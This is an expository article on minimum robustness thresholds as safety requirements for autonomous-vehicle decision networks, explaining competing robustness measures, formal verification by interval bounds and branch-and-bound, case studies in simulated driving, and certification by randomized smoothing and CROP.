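# Minimum robustness thresholds as safety requirements for autonomous vehicle decision systems

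## What does it mean to require that a driving decision be 95 percent robust?

An automated vehicle's decision system uses sensor readings to choose an action, such as braking, holding speed, steering slightly left or changing lane, several times a second. In many designs, the output of a neural network trained on data determines the action, instead of rules written by engineers. Such networks have a well-documented weakness: a change in the input too small for a person to notice can switch the chosen action. A minimum robustness threshold is a safety requirement that addresses this weakness by requiring the decision to stay the same, or at least safe, under a minimum share of disturbances, such as 95 percent.

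The phrase "95 percent robust" can refer to at least five different quantities, and the same vehicle can meet the threshold on one and fall far short on another.

### From the sensors to the action

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the usual chain as a short formula. The world W contains the real objects around the car. Sensors turn it into raw data, and perception software turns the raw data into an object map, a list of road users with their positions, sizes and classes. The driving policy DP reads the map and produces the response R. Perception makes mistakes, so the map equals W + E, where E is the error, and the response is

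R = DP(W + E).

The error E can be a missed object, a phantom object, a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle, or a real object in slightly the wrong place. For the policy, E is the disturbance. Piazzoni and colleagues cite the fatal collision of March 2018, in which an experimental automated car hit a pedestrian at night. On their reading of the investigation, the car's decision making could not cope with realistic perception errors.

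Other designs have no object map. In an end-to-end system, a single network maps camera pixels directly to a command. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained steering networks of this kind and drove them in a simulator. For these systems, the disturbance is a change in the pixels themselves, such as one caused by fog, darkness or a low sun.

The policy is a function from states to actions, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) write as π: S → A in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Training adjusts this function to collect more reward over many trial runs in reinforcement learning, or to copy an expert in imitation learning. Ghalan and colleagues used imitation learning. They first trained their networks to copy a conventional path-following controller, then let the networks drive the simulated road and added the controller's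 correction to the training data each time one strayed. Once training ends, such a policy is fixed and always produces the same action for the same input, so any percentage attached to it comes from the choice of scenes and disturbances.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of small operations. One node multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, and the next typically passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. When there are a few possible actions, the last layer outputs a score for each, and the network's decision is the action with the highest score.

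A safety requirement is a condition on behaviour that a system either meets or doesn't. Albarghouthi puts such conditions in the form "for any input with this property, the output has that property". In one of his examples, a robot controller must not output "move right" in any state with an obstacle to the right. Ghalan and colleagues derive their condition from geometry. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, mirrors included, which leaves (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on either side. From the speed and the wheelbase, they calculate that a steering error of 0.0120 of the steering limit, or about 0.84 degrees, would use up this room if it lasted 1.85 seconds.

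This example also shows why requirements come in two versions, "stays the same" and "stays safe". Requiring the same output is sensible for a choice between braking and driving on, but it would be absurd for a steering angle, which instead has to stay within a tolerance of the original. Neither requirement guarantees that the original decision was good, since a policy that always accelerates is perfectly robust by either measure.

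### Why a small change can flip the decision

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) points out that an image classifier's input space has thousands or millions of dimensions, while a finite set of training examples covers that space only thinly. Even a small network for handwritten digits has over 60,000 parameters. The paper shows car photographs that a leading network of the time labelled correctly, next to almost identical copies that it labelled as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse. Resizing, cropping or a change of lighting can cause such errors, as can deliberate tampering.

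A decision that depends on many inputs can be less robust because small changes to each input add up. The smallest images in the steering study measure 84 by 28 pixels in three colours, so each consists of 7,056 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose, much more simply than in any real network, that the score for braking exceeds the score for driving on by 2.94, and that each number affects this lead with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every number by 0.005, roughly one step on a 256-step brightness scale, always in the harmful direction, reduces the lead by 7,056 × 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 3.5. This exceeds the original lead, so the car drives on.

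If each number instead changes by a random amount of up to 0.005 in either direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.02. Such noise would practically never flip the decision, even though it stays within the same limits as the change that did. Much of the confusion about robustness percentages comes from this difference between the worst disturbance and an ordinary one.

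### Local robustness

The standard definition concerns one scene at a time. In the form that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give it, a policy π is locally robust at the scene x, for disturbances of size ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: π(x′) = π(x).

The double bars denote the distance between inputs, commonly measured as the largest change to any single number in the input, so ε = 0.005 allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.005. A single x′ that changes the action is a counterexample and refutes the property. In the arithmetic above, the decision is locally robust at ε = 0.004 but not at 0.005, and it stops being robust near 0.0042. The certified radius of a decision is the largest ε for which a verification method can guarantee local robustness.

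Katz and colleagues name two drawbacks. A result for one scene may not hold in unchecked scenes, and someone has to pick an acceptable ε for each scene. The right ε does depend on the scene. Far behind a stationary car, braking now and braking half a second later are both reasonable. The policy has to switch between them somewhere in that region, so a tiny ε there does no harm. Ten metres behind the same car, the decision to brake should hold even under large changes to the input.

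Global robustness doesn't solve this. It requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, get the same decision. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this too strong for practical use, and the reason is easy to see when the decision is a choice between discrete actions. If a chain of steps no larger than ε connects every scene to every other, each step has to preserve the action, so the policy has to choose the same action in every scene.

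### Disturbance size, threshold and confidence

A robustness requirement that tolerates some failures and that engineers check by sampling needs three numbers. The first, ε, is the maximum size of the disturbances the requirement covers. The second, τ, is the threshold, the smallest share of those disturbances that the decision must withstand. The third, 1−δ, is the confidence level, which is how often the test procedure gives a correct bound on that share. A complete requirement might state that, in each listed scene, at least 95 percent (τ) of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel (ε) must leave the decision to brake unchanged, and that the test must establish this with 99 percent confidence (1−δ).

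ε describes the sensors and the road, τ describes the vehicle, and 1−δ describes the test. Running ten times as many trials can raise the confidence level or tighten the bound, but it doesn't change how the car behaves. A system can be "robust with 95 percent confidence" with a τ of 60 percent. A worst-case proof corresponds to τ = 100 percent within its disturbance set and needs no δ because it involves no sampling.

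Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, distinguish the same three numbers using different letters, but they have reservations about the resulting requirement because it concerns the probability that a probability stays under a limit, and each extra parameter needs its own justification. The complaint is fair, but leaving out one of the numbers would only hide from the reader a choice that still has to be made.

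### Five quantities under one name

Mu and Lim list six measures that are called robustness and find no agreement on which is right. The following five readings of "95 percent" matter most for a driving requirement.

*The proved share of scenes.* Take n test scenes x₁ to xₙ and count those where the worst case is harmless:

proved share = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[π(x′) = π(xᵢ) for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε].

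The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside holds and as 0 if it doesn't. Here 95 percent means that in 95 scenes out of 100 no disturbance in the set changes the decision. It leaves open whether the other five have counterexamples or the proof method failed to reach a result. Computing the true share is infeasible for large networks, since even a small greyscale image has more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, so people publish bounds instead. Mu and Lim explain that proofs bound the true share from below. Attacks, which search for a counterexample and often miss one, bound it from above, and the gap between the two bounds is often wide.

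The figure also depends on exactly how the property is defined. Katz and colleagues checked a prototype collision-avoidance network for aircraft at five arbitrary inputs, keeping the disturbance size at 0.018. They required that no score change by more than a set tolerance. The network passed at three of the five inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02 and at all five with 0.03. Changing only the tolerance thus raised the proved share from 60 to 100 percent, although five inputs prove little about the aircraft system.

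Researchers in this field call such a scene "certified". Ghalan and colleagues warn that the word means only that a computed bound stayed under a limit, not that a regulator has approved a vehicle for road use.

*The share of disturbances around one scene.* Fix the scene x, draw disturbances d at random from a stated distribution, and ask how often the action survives:

disturbance share at x = P(π(x + d) = π(x)).

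*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this approach to work by Webb and others in 2018. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets the probability as a long-run frequency, the proportion of harmless disturbances in an endless series of independent ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the idea between average-case and worst-case performance, because the decision has to hold under most disturbances but may fail under a few. This is a natural thing to measure for a car, which meets sensor noise far more often than deliberate attacks. A benchmark of image classifiers shows that this measure has little to do with the proved share.

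*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models, including an ordinary classifier of small photographs. Under uniform random noise of size 0.03, the classifier's label stayed correct for 97.64 percent of disturbances on average. Under strong attacks that search for the worst case, its accuracy was 0.0 percent. The comparison is rough, because the noise figure counts only images the classifier got right to begin with, while the attack figure counts all of them, and the attacks have their own size setting. The test did not involve driving, but it shows that a classifier can score very well on one measure and zero on the other.

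The average in the same data is 97.64 percent, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 93.48 percent of the images individually keep their label under at least 95 percent of the noise. The data would therefore pass a requirement that the average reach 95 percent but fail a requirement that 95 percent of scenes each reach 95 percent. The formulas also differ slightly. Zhao checks whether the disturbed output equals the undisturbed one, while Zhang and colleagues check whether it equals the correct label. A safety engineer surely wants the second version, because it gives no credit for a wrong decision that stays the same under disturbance.

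*The probability that two nearby inputs agree.* No scene is fixed here. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the distribution of scenes that the vehicle meets, keep the pair only if the two are close, and compare the decisions:

pair probability = P(π(x) = π(x′) | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε).

This is a simplified version of what Mangal and colleagues proposed under the name probabilistic robustness. Their own condition concerns the network's numerical output f and limits how fast it may change:

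P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖ | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ τ.

The condition requires that, with probability at least τ, the outputs for a pair of inputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. It can be applied directly to a steering angle. For a choice between actions, it has to be applied to the actions' scores, and the highest-scoring action can change even when the scores change only slightly. Mangal and colleagues argue that in a non-malicious setting only pairs that are likely to occur matter, and that a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They also outlined an algorithm for checking the condition but had not evaluated it when they published.

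The pair probability gives too little weight to rare scenes. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs show open road and 10 percent show people close to the kerb, that the inputs are equally spread out within each kind, and that no open-road input lies close to a kerb input. Then the close pairs split in the ratio 0.9² to 0.1², so about 98.8 percent of them show open road. If the policy were perfectly steady on open road but decided by coin toss near the kerb, half the kerb pairs would disagree and the pair probability would still be 99.4 percent. Zhao describes a related global measure, which averages the disturbance share over the input distribution. It would give the kerb scenes their full 10 percent weight, which is better, but strong results on open road could still easily hide failures near the kerb.

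*The share of episodes that end without failure.* An episode is a whole run, such as a lap or a trip, in closed loop: each action changes what the sensors pick up next. With sₜ for the state at time t and U for the set of failure states,

episode share = P(sₜ is outside U for every t from 0 to T),

and the usual estimate is the number of clean runs divided by the number of runs. *ROVER* (2025) reports a small mobile-robot policy in this way: after retraining, the robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs. What counts as failure is part of the definition, since the same work also scores the robot on sharp turns, late arrival and lingering.

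Reading the 95 percent as a share of episodes comes closest to what the public means by safety. Zhao insists that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and he lists measures that engineers use at that level: failures per hour, failures per demand, and the probability that a mission succeeds. But a share of episodes depends on much besides the policy. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a policy for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses. They first found a starting position from which it did lose, then showed that a slightly longer paddle fixes the problem without any change to the policy. They didn't have the dynamics of the real game, so there they only checked robustness at individual states.

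In the simulated steering study, the proof results and the whole-lap results sometimes differed, in both directions. Across twelve informative cases (two roads, two networks on each, and fog, night or low sun), the networks stayed in their lane in seven, while a proof succeeded in five. The two lane-keeping cases without a proof were fog and night on the city road. Each lap had a single fog density throughout, but the proof also covers densities that change from point to point along the route. For some of those combinations, the steering error averaged along the route reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The opposite mismatch occurred with a network trained only on clear weather. At full strength, its computed error was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, yet it left the lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues point to intermediate strengths, where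 the error does exceed the tolerance, but that explanation seems incomplete because the laps ran at full strength.

*The network's own confidence score.* Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

score of action i = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

With two actions and a lead of 2.94, the higher-scoring action gets a confidence score of 0.95. A display might well show this as "brake, 95 percent", but it is not a measure of robustness, because the formula uses only one input and no disturbances. The decision in the earlier arithmetic has a score of 95 percent and flips when each pixel value shifts by 0.005. If the weights were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the score would be the same, but each pixel value would have to shift by more than 0.4 to flip the decision. Doubling all the raw scores raises the confidence score from 95 to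 99.7 percent without changing any decision, because the largest raw score stays the largest for every possible input. The shares above that compare decisions therefore don't change either.

### Two policies, one threshold

A small invented example can be used to compare the real measures. It has 100 test scenes with a pedestrian near the road, and the right decision in each is to brake. Each scene has a set of exactly 1,000 equally likely disturbances, so a computer can try them all. Two policies both brake in every undisturbed scene.

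Policy A fails to brake under 20 of the 1,000 disturbances in every scene. Policy B always brakes in 96 scenes, but in the remaining four it fails to brake under 600 of the 1,000 disturbances. An episode consists of 50 decisions in one scene, with a fresh disturbance each time, and it counts as a failure if the policy fails to brake even once. Any two disturbed versions of the same scene count as a nearby pair.

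| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved share of scenes | 0% | 96% |
| Disturbance share, average over scenes | 98% | 97.6% |
| Disturbance share, worst scene | 98% | 40% |
| Probability that a nearby pair agrees | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Share of episodes without failure | 36.4% | 96% |

With a threshold of 95 percent, policy A passes on the disturbance share in every scene but fails completely on the proved share. Its episode share is poor because 0.98 to the 50th power is 0.364. Policy B passes four of the five tests and fails only the requirement that each scene reach 95 percent. If its four bad scenes all show a child at dusk, that failure is the result to worry about.

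The episode row also assumes that disturbances are independent from one decision to the next. If the disturbance is a smear on the lens that lasts for all 50 decisions, policy A gets through 98 percent of its episodes rather than 36 percent. Counting any single lapse as a failure is also strict, since a car that fails to brake for a fifth of a second usually has time to recover. Piazzoni and colleagues make the related point that losing track of an object for one long stretch can matter more than the average perception error over the same period.

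### A percentage needs a disturbance set

All the disturbance shares in the table depend on which 1,000 disturbances someone chose. A different list could change every share even if both policies stayed the same.

The robustness figure depends heavily on the choice of ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the decision becomes 100 percent robust in any scene that doesn't lie exactly on the border between two actions. If ε is so large that the set contains every possible input, a policy that ever chooses more than one action can't have a worst-case proof for any scene. A developer who wants a good figure can usually get one by choosing an ε between these extremes. The classifier that kept its label under 97.64 percent of the noise at size 0.03 dropped to 76.19 percent at size 0.08, 61.65 at 0.10 and 47.07 at 0.12. The figure also depends on the distribution of the noise. At size 0.12, Zhang and colleagues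 got 47.07 percent for the same network with uniform noise, 30.6 with Gaussian noise and 29.79 with Laplace noise.

No calculation on the network can determine which set is right. Huang and colleagues leave both the region around an image and the permitted manipulations to the user, who has to know what the camera will encounter. For a vehicle, that knowledge comes from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is approved to drive. The popular choice of set, all pixel changes up to some ε, matches such conditions poorly. Ghalan and colleagues observe that a set of this kind large enough to contain the night-time version of a daylight scene also contains pictures that no camera could produce. A bound over the whole set therefore reveals little about driving at night.

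They replaced it with a narrower set. For each point on the road they rendered one clear image and one in full fog, and took all the blends between the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Before that, they had tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area (1 would be a perfect match). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, and they dropped the formula. Two disturbance sets both called "fog" can therefore give the same network different robustness figures, even within one simulator.

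## How can a decision be proved to withstand every small disturbance?

A proof that a decision withstands every small disturbance has to cover the whole set of disturbances at once. Testing them one at a time can't provide that proof, because even if a million disturbances fail to change the decision, the next one might. Covering the whole set is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and ReLU (rectified linear unit), a step that replaces negative values with zero.

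*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the task with three objects: the policy network f, a set X of inputs that the vehicle might receive in the scene, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. In the survey's example, a robot's lidar (a laser range sensor) detects an obstacle straight ahead. X contains that reading and every reading within the sensor's noise, while Y contains every output that gives "forward" the highest score. The decision is safe in this scene if f maps no input in X to an output in Y.

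One way is to have a solver search for an input in X whose output lies in Y. The solver either returns one as a counterexample or shows that none exists. The alternative is to calculate a set R that contains every output the network can produce from X, usually along with some that it can't. If R and Y don't overlap, the decision is proved safe. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe. If R is only partly inside Y, the result is inconclusive.

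### Interval bounds on a network with two inputs

The simplest way to calculate R is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value and carries these two values forward layer by layer. An invented network is small enough to do this by hand. Its inputs are the car's speed x₁ and the nearness of an obstacle x₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it has two hidden nodes and two actions:

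h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score for braking = h₁
score for driving on = h₂ + 0.5

In the scene x = (0.6, 0.4), the hidden values are 1.0 and 0.2. Braking scores 1.0 and driving on scores 0.7, so the car brakes.

Now each input can change by up to ε = 0.05, so speed lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and nearness between 0.35 and 0.45. Their sum lies between 0.90 and 1.10. Speed minus nearness lies between 0.10 (lowest speed, highest nearness) and 0.30 (highest speed, lowest nearness). Neither range includes negative numbers, so the ReLU changes nothing. Braking scores at least 0.90 and driving on at most 0.80. This proves that the car brakes for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

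At ε = 0.08, the same steps give a braking score of at least 0.84 and a driving-on score of at most 0.86. The ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Yet the decision is perfectly robust at this ε. Speed exceeds nearness throughout the set, so the lead of braking over driving on is

(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5,

which never falls below 0.14 while x₂ is at least 0.32. Speed cancels out of the lead, and interval arithmetic misses this. The braking score only falls to 0.84 at a speed of 0.52, while the driving-on score only reaches 0.86 at a speed of 0.68, and no single input has both speeds.

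| ε | Braking score | Driving-on score | Interval proof | What the network really does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | Succeeds | Always brakes |
| 0.08 | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.54 to 0.86 | Fails | Always brakes |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.50 to 1.10 | Fails | Drives on at (0.6, 0.2) |

The interval method can certify this decision only up to an ε of just under 0.075, although the decision holds up to 0.15. When the proof fails, we cannot tell from the two ranges whether a disturbance can actually change the network's decision. At 0.20 one can, but at 0.08 the proof fails only because the interval arithmetic is too imprecise.

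Verifiers tighten such bounds in two main ways. Linear relaxation records each node's bounds as formulas in the inputs instead of as numbers, so that terms like x₁ can cancel. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the method bounds the kink with straight lines above and below, which loosens the bounds somewhat. Branch-and-bound cuts an undecided set into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Here, cutting the ε = 0.08 set at a speed of 0.6 is enough to prove that braking scores higher throughout the set. In the slower half, braking scores at least 0.84 and driving on at most 0.78. In the faster half, braking scores at least 0.92 and driving on at most 0.86.

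Branch-and-bound keeps cutting until it has proved that the decision holds on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. Marzari and colleagues describe current verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, as combining linear relaxation with two kinds of cut. One divides the range of an input, as above, and the other divides the cases by whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or a negative number.

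### Why exact checking can take so long

If a solver fixes whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative, the whole network becomes a linear formula. Finding an unsafe input is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, though no known method can always do this.

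Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of logic puzzles with no known fast general solution. A single ReLU can compute a logical "or", because if a and b are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. With enough such parts, and some extra nodes that force the inputs to be 0 or 1, one can build a network that produces an "unsafe" output only if a long logical formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly. The proof concerns the worst case, and a particular driving network may be much easier to verify.

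In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) give an early example of the computation such a proof requires in practice. Their network predicted suitable motions for a car on a simulated highway from 84 inputs describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles around it and the road. The safety requirement was never to suggest a large leftward speed while another vehicle was on the left. They translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program, using whole-number variables to mark the state of each ReLU, and had a solver find the largest leftward speed the network could suggest in that situation.

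They did this for several networks trained on the same data, labelled 4×10 to 4×60, apparently for four layers of 10 to 60 nodes. On a 12-core machine, the calculation took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network and 13,351 seconds (about 3.7 hours) for the 4×50 network. Time didn't rise steadily with size, since the 4×20 network took 549 seconds and the larger 4×25 network only 28. The maximum speeds also varied, from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, so training the networks on the same data did not make them equally safe.

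For the 4×60 network, the solver ran out of time before it found the maximum leftward speed, but it proved in just over three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. A safety requirement usually needs only an upper limit like this. This limit may still be too high, because a car moving sideways at 3 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in little more than a second.

### An undecided scene counts as not certified

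For each scene, a verifier returns one of three results: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or unknown. Unknown results come from loose bounds, expired time limits and parts of the network that the software can't process.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 scenes, proves 88 robust, finds counterexamples in four and leaves eight undecided. The true share of robust scenes is between 88 and 96 percent, so a 95 percent requirement might be met, but this has not been proved. The share to report is the proved 88 percent. Excluding the undecided scenes would give 88 out of 92, or 95.7 percent, and the vehicle would pass. It would also allow a less thorough test to produce a higher score, since a shorter time limit moves difficult scenes from "refuted" to "unknown" and out of the calculation.

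A proved percentage is thus a lower limit that depends on the verifier as well as the vehicle. In the two-input example at ε = 0.08, plain interval arithmetic fails to certify the one scene, but a single cut certifies it without any change to the network.

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues ran into nearly every cause of an unknown result. They built a small robot car that follows a track of Lego road plates, and trained a network on 385 photographs to locate the centre of the track in the camera image. To make verification easier, they shrank the images to 112 by 112 greyscale pixels and kept the network to 234,136 parameters. They wanted to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε moves the predicted point by no more than a set tolerance.

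None of the tools the researchers tried proved that the decision withstands every small disturbance. They found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, without modification, for a network that outputs coordinates instead of choosing a class. Of the four verifiers they could install through a common interface, one returned "unknown", two could not process the network's structure and one stopped with an error. Another tool calculated output bounds. For a change of 0.001 per pixel, it placed the centre of the track between 9 and 107 horizontally and between 19 and 97 vertically in a 112 × 112 pixel image. For a change of 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image.

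These bounds don't show how sensitive the network is to its input, although Bukhari and colleagues interpret them that way. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary 256-step image, and it would be surprising if so small a change could move the prediction across most of the picture. In the two-input example, arithmetic alone produces the same looseness on a smaller scale. Bukhari and colleagues also trained a second version of the network with the robustness property built into its training goal. It satisfied the property far more often in tests, but its bounds at 0.001 were no tighter (8 to 107 and 15 to 97), which also suggests that the looseness comes largely from the calculation.

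### Verifying simulated cars

Marabou is an open-source verifier that combines linear programming with a logic solver. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied it to an agent that parks an Audi in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Five times a second, the agent's network receives the last five frames of 61 lidar distances, along with some vehicle signals, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse. The agent parks successfully in 96 percent of attempts.

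The team picked three moments from successful runs in which other vehicles stood dangerously close, and defined two dangerous outputs for each. In one scene, with a car on either side of the parking slot, one dangerous output was a hard acceleration to the left, defined as a throttle of at least 0.9, steering of −0.75 or less and almost no braking. The team used Marabou to check all six dangerous outputs, and none occurred with undisturbed sensor readings.

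Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the lidar readings and ran each test 1,000 times. With Gaussian noise, the hard acceleration to the left occurred in 11 percent of cases. Gaussian noise did more harm than pixel noise, which overwrites individual lidar readings. In almost all the tests, violations became more common as the noise grew, then rarer because the car increasingly stood still. Nobody had trained the agent to do this under noise. The researchers suspect that heavy penalties for collisions had taught it to move only when the way was clearly free.

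These results are weaker than the word "verification" suggests. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying input ranges to future work, so Marabou seems to have checked one fixed input at a time. Running the network once on that input gives the same answer. If so, the 11 percent is a share of disturbances estimated by sampling. The six clean results concern three individual readings, but a proof of local robustness would have to let all 305 lidar values vary together. The range of outputs counted as dangerous is also narrow, since a throttle of 0.89 with the same steering would have passed.

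Camera images make the task harder because they give the network so many inputs. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce this number with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each picture from a CARLA camera into a short list of numbers, eight in the example they plot, and the decoder turns the list back into a picture. They attach the decoder to the front of the driving network, so the combined network maps eight numbers to a steering action and α,β-CROWN only has to check a region in eight dimensions. To cover disturbances, they retrain the autoencoder on pictures with altered brightness or motion blur.

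This resembles the blends of clear and foggy images in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, where a single number described the fog. In both cases, the smaller set excludes pictures that no camera could take, along with some that a camera could. Such a proof covers only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the driving network reacts almost identically to an original picture and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1 percent of the output. They can measure that difference on the pictures they have, but an unusual object that the autoencoder has not learned to reconstruct would be missing from the verified region. They also build the region for an action, such as turning left, from pictures for which the driving network already chooses that action, so the proof tests whether the network is consistent but not whether the action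 is correct.

All four of these teams worked with simulated cars or a toy-sized robot, and verifying a full-sized vehicle would be much harder. Even the toy's camera produces images of 3,280 by 2,464 pixels, about 640 times as many pixels as went into the network that the verifiers couldn't handle. Some research systems for driving now build on language models with billions of parameters, thousands of times more than that network had. Network design is also an obstacle. Bukhari and colleagues report that many tools support only a few types of layer, and Marzari and colleagues, in their survey, list the verification of transformers, the type of network behind language models, as not yet directly usable for reinforcement learning policies. Verifiers have done better on image classifiers, but that work usually covers small changes to the pixels of one picture, not the whole range of conditions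 on a road.

### Averaging the decision over noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It replaces the policy π with a smoothed policy, which runs π on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and takes the most frequent action:

smoothed π(x) = the action a with the largest P(π(x + d) = a).

Here d is Gaussian noise, which adds to every input number an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If p is the probability of the most frequent action, and p is above one half, the smoothed decision stays the same for every disturbance shorter than

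r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Length here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, not the largest change to any one number.

The formula is easiest to derive when the boundary between braking and driving on is straight. Let the scene x lie on the braking side at distance r from the boundary. Noise parallel to the boundary makes no difference. Perpendicular to the boundary, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the policy keeps braking as long as this variable, measured towards the boundary, doesn't exceed r. This happens with probability p = Φ(r/σ), and solving for r gives the formula. A disturbance of length t straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of braking to Φ((r − t)/σ), which stays above one half until t reaches r.

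The formula still holds for real boundaries, which are curved and jagged, because a straight boundary is the worst case. Suppose the system chooses braking for 95 percent of the noisy inputs around x. A disturbance shifts these inputs and moves some of them out of the braking region. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that among all regions containing 95 percent of the inputs, one with a straight edge perpendicular to the shift loses the most.

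If p is the share of Gaussian noise that leaves the decision unchanged, the radius is zero at p = 0.50, about 1.28σ at 0.90, 1.64σ at 0.95 and 2.33σ at 0.99. Smoothing therefore connects the share of random disturbances a decision survives to the size below which the smoothed decision survives all of them. For example, if the decision is unchanged under 95 percent of the noise, the smoothed decision is guaranteed to survive every disturbance shorter than 1.64σ.

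The invented camera example from the previous section can be used to check the formula. It had 7,056 pixel values, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and a lead of 2.94 for braking. Its boundary is straight, at a distance of 2.94/(0.1 · √7,056) = 0.35. With noise of σ = 0.2, π brakes with probability Φ(0.35/0.2), about 96 percent, and the formula gives r = 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35, exactly the distance to the boundary. The disturbance that flipped the decision changed every pixel by 0.005, so its length is 0.005 × 84 = 0.42, just outside the radius. But noise of σ = 0.2 is heavy, at a fifth of the range from black to white. Many networks would no longer recognise the road under it, and p would fall sharply. A small σ keeps p high, but the radius is then small because the formula multiplies by σ.

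The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, so the vehicle has to perform the averaging while driving, and the original network remains as fragile as before. Testers cannot compute p exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from random draws and use a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence level.

### CROP and actions with a value

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted smoothing to policies that rank actions by Q-value. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the policy picks the action with the highest one. Instead of counting how often each action wins, CROP averages each action's Q-value over the noise. With Q₁ and Q₂ for the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, and all Q-values between V_min and V_max, the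 certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))].

The fractions rescale the two values to between 0 and 1. If the rescaled values are p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p), because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

With a range of 0 to 10, averaged values of 8 and 6, and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253) ≈ 0.029. Widening the range to 0 to 20, with the other values unchanged, reduces the radius to about 0.014. The radius therefore depends heavily on the range, which nobody knows in advance for a trained Q-network. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a large sample of states and clip any output that falls outside it. With clipping, a bad estimate doesn't invalidate the mathematics, but it can shrink the radius or change the policy that the certificate describes.

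They also replace Q₁ with a statistical lower bound and Q₂ with an upper bound. With their 10,000 noise samples per state and a 5 percent error rate, each bound lies about 1.2 percent of the range from the measured average. So if the values of two actions differ by less than about 2.4 percent of the range, the method can't certify the choice between them, however stable it is.

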